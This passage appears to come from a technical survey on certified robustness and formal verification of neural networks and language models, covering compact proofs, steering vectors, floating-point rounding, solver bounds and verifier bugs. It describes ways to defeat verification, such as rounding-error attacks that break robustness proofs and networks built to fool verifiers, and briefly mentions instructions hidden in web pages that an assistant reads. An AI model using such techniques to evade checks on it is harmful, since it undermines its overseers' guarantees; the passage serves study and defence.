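The methods above work in much the same way whatever the model has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding a particular model can make a proof shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head, 32 numbers per token, and no MLP or normalization, so its logits are exactly the sum of a direct contribution from the last token and a contribution from attention.

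The head's weights make it give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copy whatever it attends to. The proofs keep the parts of the model that this explanation covers and give everything else the worst values it could have. This is a worst-case version of the deletions researchers use to test explanations.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
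|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best of the faster proofs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| A faster proof with a cruder bound on the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. It works because softmax produces weighted averages, so if the model is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the full input.

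Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle to going further was the way small errors combine. The matrix that determines the attention scores is almost entirely one pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so approximating the whole matrix by this pattern leaves only a small error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and approximating each of those separately leaves several small errors. In the worst case, these combine into an error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial. Multiplying Lipschitz bounds produces the same looseness, which here arises within a single attention head. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice, in which case there may be no short proof either.

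Later work extended the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports bounds near the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of its models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims to bound an MLP in time proportional to its number of parameters, without running it on every input.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in all layers of a model with one shared list of features. If the description has an error of at most e before a layer with Lipschitz constant K, its error afterwards is at most K · e plus a new error from that layer. Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the resulting bound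 is vacuous for the full model but not for a single MLP layer.

Changing the crosscoder's training can shrink the part that comes from interactions. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for 30% of the total feature contribution to a neuron. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron preserved 63% of the layer's measured contribution with the penalty, compared with 10% without it.

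### Flat regions around real activations

Measurements on trained models look much more reassuring than the bounds. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changes one prompt's activation into another's, just after the first layer. The output barely changes, then switches quickly at a boundary, then barely changes again. Untrained models don't have these flat regions, and the boundaries get sharper with more training and in larger models.

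A move between two prompts usually crosses one sharp boundary between regions where the output is nearly constant, but hundreds or thousands of the gates inside the MLPs change sign along the way. This is a problem for verifiers that split the work into cases according to which neurons are on, because even a region where the output is nearly constant can contain a huge number of cases. The output also changes steeply at the boundaries, so a model can be very stable around most real activations and still have a large global Lipschitz constant.

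How strongly a model responds to a change in its activations depends heavily on the direction of the change. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in an early layer toward various directions, without changing their length, and measured the effect near the end of the model. On one measure, the effect was about 70 times as large for the most sensitive direction as for the least sensitive. Direction also matters when activations are replaced using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation from a few learned features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites Wes Gurnee's finding that replacing an activation with this reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size did.

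Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then compared single directions with mixtures of two. For directions that represent concepts such as gender or wealth, a mixture has to be slightly larger to have the same effect. They summarize this with an exponent p, which is 2 if mixtures behave the same as single directions. The median was 2.3 for concept directions and about 2.0 for random ones. An exponent of 2.3 means an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be about 5% larger than either alone. The difference is small, but it appeared in all six models they tested.

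These results are not guarantees. The response curves are medians over 30 prompts of five tokens each, so up to half of the prompts may react more strongly than the curves show. The tests also cover a limited number of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some were chosen by searching for especially sensitive directions, but a search can miss the worst case.

### How large steering vectors are

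Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give examples of steering in Gemma-2-9B with the prompt "The other day I met someone who". Rotating the activation by 20° toward a feminine direction produced text about a woman's earrings and engagement ring, and rotating it by 30° toward poverty produced text about a man with no money for food. Rotating a vector by an angle α moves it by 2 · sin(α/2) times its length, which is 35% of its length for 20° and 52% for 30°.

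Ataei's certificate for a single attention head is most accurate for changes below about 0.4%, and these steering vectors are roughly 90 to 130 times that size. For changes this large, any bound based on score ranges is nearly useless. In a head whose scores can reach 100, as in BERT and GPT-2, moving the query token by 35% can change each score by up to 35, so the bound excludes almost no pattern of attention.

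Certificates for GPT-2's embeddings also cover only small changes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* examines two first-layer heads that earlier research identified as detecting repeated words, and tries to certify which token each attends to most. When every number in the embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, it certified one head on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one. At 0.002, it certified neither. The paper estimates that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. For later layers, it estimates the error of its linear approximation from samples and multiplies by a safety factor, so those results are not strictly proofs.

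Even tighter bounds could not certify that the output stays the same under all perturbations as large as a steering vector. In the Gemma example, that guarantee would be false, because a ball with a radius of 35% around the activation contains the vector that turned the text toward earrings and engagement rings. A more realistic goal is to prove that adding one particular vector leaves some other behaviour intact on every prompt, for example that a vector for a cheerful tone doesn't stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The perturbation set then contains only that vector, and its direct effect on any logit difference is known up to the final scale. The proof would still have to bound its indirect effect for every prompt.

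## What a correct proof leaves out

A certificate covers a mathematical description of a model and a stated set of perturbations. Even a correct theorem can fail to protect a deployed model if the arithmetic on real hardware differs from the arithmetic in the proof, if the verifier has a bug, or if the model faces a perturbation outside the set, which an attacker is free to choose.

### Proofs use exact numbers and models use rounded ones

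Most proofs about neural networks treat every number as exact, but computers store a fixed number of binary digits and round after each operation. Single precision keeps 24 digits, and bfloat16, a format common in language models, keeps 8. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 gives 256, so the order of operations matters. For example, (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0, but (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same model can produce slightly different scores on different hardware.

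Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, so a verifier can bound it on an interval by evaluating it at the two ends. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic.

If each operation has a relative error of at most u, a computed sum of n products can be wrong by about n · u times the sum of the products' absolute values. For the 768 numbers that represent a token in GPT-2, n · u is about 0.00005 in single precision. In bfloat16 it is 3, so the worst-case error is larger than the largest possible value of the sum. Hardware usually multiplies in bfloat16 but adds in single precision, which avoids most of this error.

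Later layers can amplify these rounding errors. If 23 residual layers follow, and the residual branch in each has a Lipschitz bound of 1, each layer can double the error, so an error of 10⁻⁷ could grow to 0.84. Let e be a proven limit on how far rounding can move any score, for every input in the perturbation set. The deployed model keeps its answer if the lead in exact arithmetic stays above 2e, because rounding can lower the top score by e and raise a rival's by e. The risk that rounding changes the answer is therefore greatest where the proven lead is small.

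Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for cases where rounding error makes a network violate a robustness proof. They took small image networks and a complete verifier called MIPVerify, and darkened each test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. Then they searched for an allowed change to the image that made the running program give a different answer. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network and found such a change in 82 of the 320 cases, although the verifier had proved that none existed. One fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

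CROWN was safer here because its bounds are looser. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still fool it with a network built for the purpose. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) also presents networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes. This matters if someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a model from an untrusted supplier.

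Rounding can also make a certified radius slightly too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found changes inside the certified radius that altered the classifier's answer. Their search succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier for handwritten digits, and up to 15% on a neural network. For these figures, the size of each change was computed in ordinary rounded arithmetic. The success rates fell but stayed above zero when a proven upper limit on the size was used instead.

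Subtracting a small constant from every radius doesn't solve the problem, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues could still break some certificates after reducing the radius by 0.1.

### Bounds that stay valid after rounding

A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding error with outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and is computing an upper limit on 3 × (1/3). Ordinary rounding gives 3 × 0.333 = 0.999, which is below the true value of 1. Outward rounding replaces 1/3 with the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, so the product lies between 0.999 and 1.01. Jin and colleagues recommend this kind of interval arithmetic for certified radii.

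The deployed model makes rounding errors too. Intervals can cover these as well, but only if the verifier's developers know exactly how the model does its arithmetic. Jia and Rinard warn that a faster convolution algorithm or a switch to bfloat16 could invalidate the result, so they want developers to state which implementations a guarantee covers. Exact arithmetic would avoid the problem, but they knew of no deep learning library that offers it.

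Another option is to put the model's numbers on a grid, with every activation a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the error stays below half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, whatever order the hardware added the terms in. This is harder in transformers because softmax and normalization produce values off the grid. The model would have to round those too, and a tiny error near a rounding threshold could still move a value to the wrong multiple.

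Research papers often leave floating-point error for later. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state that their soundness theorems concern real arithmetic, while the results in their tables come from ordinary floating-point runs unless marked otherwise. They do provide interval-arithmetic checks for their softmax step.

### When a solver reports too low a maximum

Certificates from an optimization solver have a further source of error. The conic certificate for an attention head is the maximum of a relaxation, and a solver only approximates that maximum. If the reported number is slightly too low, it isn't a valid upper bound. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, Ataei found that in 230 of 60,154 cases the solver's raw value was below a value already known to be attainable, by as much as 0.00066.

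The remedy uses duality, which can turn even an inaccurate solution into a valid bound. Suppose we want the largest x between 0 and 1 with 3x ≤ 1. The answer is 1/3. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the product λ(1 − 3x) is never negative for an allowed x, so

x ≤ x + λ(1 − 3x) = λ + (1 − 3λ)x.

With λ = 1/3, the last term vanishes and the bound is exact. A solver working to three digits might return λ = 0.333 and report a maximum of 0.333, which is too low. The leftover term, 0.001x, adds at most 0.001 because x can't exceed 1, so the safe bound is 0.334.

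Ataei does the same for the full relaxation. It bounds the leftover linear terms using limits on each variable, bounds the leftover matrix term using an eigenvalue, and includes a small allowance for rounding in this last calculation. The bound is valid for any multipliers, so the solver can stop early. On GPT-2, looser tolerances made the solver about five times faster, and the safe bound was typically only 0.0000002 above the solver's value.

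This makes the number trustworthy for GPT-2's equations in exact arithmetic. It doesn't cover a copy of GPT-2 that runs in bfloat16.

### Testing verifiers on networks with a known answer

Bugs in a verifier are hard to find because usually nobody knows the right answer. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) points out that the annual verification competition uses majority votes when tools disagree because of numerical tolerances. If no tool finds a counterexample, the organizers treat the network as robust, so a mistake that all the tools share would go unnoticed.

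Troxell and colleagues instead build networks that are robust by construction. In a small version of one design, an input x between −1 and 1 enters two ReLUs as 0.1 + x and 0.1 − x. These add to 0.2, so the larger is always at least 0.1. The larger becomes the correct answer's score, and every rival scores 0, so the answer never changes. But each ReLU is zero for some values of x, and a verifier that bounds them separately has to allow for both being zero at once.

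The proof for attention is longer. It first bounds how far a softmax head's output can move if every number in the input changes by at most ε, using the fact that softmax at most halves a change. It then adds a classifier whose scores each have a Lipschitz bound L, with a margin of more than 2L times that movement, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

They also use linear attention, which replaces the exponential with simpler nonnegative weights. In that case, they give one token so much weight that the output must stay near that token's value vector. All these heads are small, with at most 32 tokens of 16 numbers each.

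Five verifiers tried to prove 225 robust instances:

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly called not robust | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved all 35 attention instances. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to numerical tolerances, for example when the perturbation radius was 99.9% of the largest one the network could withstand.

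Some of the "known" answers are less certain than others. For 31 instances, they come from the same kind of optimization that MIPVerify uses, which has rounding errors of its own. For 22 polynomial networks, they come from a numerical search that found no change of answer, which doesn't prove that none exists.

The most serious error appeared in a separate test, on networks known not to be robust. A prediction is robust only if no other answer can replace it. A routine in one popular verifier checked the other answers in turn but returned only the result for the last one. If the second-ranked answer could replace the prediction and the third couldn't, the tool could wrongly report that the network was robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

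### What a machine-checked verifier would add

A machine-checked proof of the verifier would rule out bugs such as ignoring all but the last rival. Developers would use a proof assistant such as Lean to show that, for every network and perturbation set the program accepts, it returns "robust" only when that is true.

Proving this for a large, fast program takes a lot of work. It may be easier to have the verifier output evidence that a small, separately proved program can check. Ataei's multipliers would be such evidence, because anyone can recompute the safe bound from them without trusting the solver.

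A proof covers only what its formal statement includes, as with the Lean proof in *BlockCert*. A proof about real numbers therefore does not cover rounding. Verifiers also tend to read networks from standard exchange files. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that these files hide details such as number formats and numerical optimizations. It instead tests tools that check the program code itself, using 912 pieces of code that range from single activation functions to complete networks.

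### Changes that no small ball describes

Even with exact arithmetic and a perfect verifier, the perturbation set can be the wrong one. Take a prompt of 100 tokens whose embeddings all have length 1, and suppose it contains the word "good". Let "great" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "good", and let "bad" have 0.85. Opposites often have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so if unrelated words have a similarity of 0, the distances are:

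| Change to the prompt | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Replace "good" with "bad" | 0.55 |
| Replace "good" with "great" | 0.63 |
| Replace ten words with unrelated ones | 4.5 |
| Add "Please" at the front | About 14 |

Adding "Please" is the most harmless change but causes the largest movement. It shifts every later token by one place, so nearly all of the first 100 positions hold a different vector.

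Ataei's tests on single heads let each normalized token move by 0.1% to 5% of its length. A ball of that size around "good" would not contain alternatives such as "great", and perhaps no other real token. Any ball large enough to reach "great" also contains "bad". Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review changes the right answer, so a model certified to give the same answer across that ball would get one of the two reviews wrong.

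Lists of allowed synonyms avoid this problem for single words. Paraphrases are harder because they also change the order and number of words, and nobody can list every sentence with the same meaning. Certificates from random deletion cover any new word, but only in a few positions, while a paraphrase can change most positions. A developer could certify a model against every output of one paraphrasing program, but a person rewriting the prompt isn't limited to those outputs.

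A long context may include text that a stranger controls completely, such as a web page that an assistant reads. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a page of 1,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible versions. The assistant's answer should also depend on what the page says, so proving that the output never changes would be pointless. A useful guarantee might be that the assistant never obeys instructions hidden in the page, but proving that would require a precise definition of obeying an instruction.

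Suppose a model always picks the highest-scoring next token. Proving that a changed prompt produces the same 200-token reply requires certifying 200 predictions in a row, and the proof covers only changes within the smallest of the 200 radii. At some point in the reply, "big" and "large" will probably have almost equal scores, and the radius there will be close to zero even though either word would do.

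Certifying only a label, such as "harmless", avoids that problem but lets the reply's wording change. In a conversation, the changed wording becomes part of the next prompt, which may then lie far outside any certified ball around the original one. The user also writes each message after reading the previous reply, so there is no fixed conversation to put a ball around.

### Does certified robustness make a model secure?

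Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness doesn't yet imply that a model is secure, and that certificates may even harm security. A certificate gives a distance around an input within which the model's answer can't change, whether that answer is right or wrong. If an attacker has already pushed an input well into a region where the model answers wrongly, that input can also get a valid certificate, so a certificate doesn't show that an input is clean.

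A certificate for an input that may have been tampered with is still informative if the attacker's change has a known limit ε. If the certified radius around the received input is larger than ε, the original input lies within that radius and must have had the same answer, so any tampering didn't change the result.

The proof also assumes that the perturbation stays within a fixed limit, which attackers don't have to respect. They can rotate an image, or make a change that is large in the certified norm but small in another. Cullen and colleagues add that many certified radii are too small to rule out even imperceptible attacks. A radius of 2 also means little to a user who doesn't know how far apart ordinary inputs are.

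A certified radius can even help an attacker, because it shows where no successful change exists and so which region a search can skip. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only people with trusted access to the model to see the radius. They also consider the research software too immature for deployment, and suggest OpenDP, a privacy project whose developers rigorously check code and proofs, as a model for better practice. One of the co-authors, Benjamin Rubinstein, had worked on the rounding attacks with Jin.

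Cullen and colleagues' final premise is that a company told its model has "guaranteed" robustness may neglect other protections, leaving what they call security theater. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with evidence about companies that use certificates. Researchers who develop certificates have voiced the same worry. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) warns that a robustness guarantee might give inexperienced users false confidence in a system such as air traffic control, where situations missing from the training data could still cause extremely bad behaviour.

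Cullen and colleagues also consider the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. They answer that false confidence is likely as long as people present certificates as proof of robustness. That is a good reason to describe certificates more carefully, but they keep their main advantage. A correct certificate covers every attack within its bound, including those not yet discovered, whereas a model's measured accuracy under attack can fall whenever someone finds a better attack.

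A certificate sets a lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack. If the arithmetic and the code are sound, no attack within radius 1, including any invented later, can push LipNeXt's accuracy on the same ImageNet images below the certified 22.4%. An attacker can still rotate the picture, so the model needs other defenses as well, but its developers don't have to recheck the bound each time a new attack appears.
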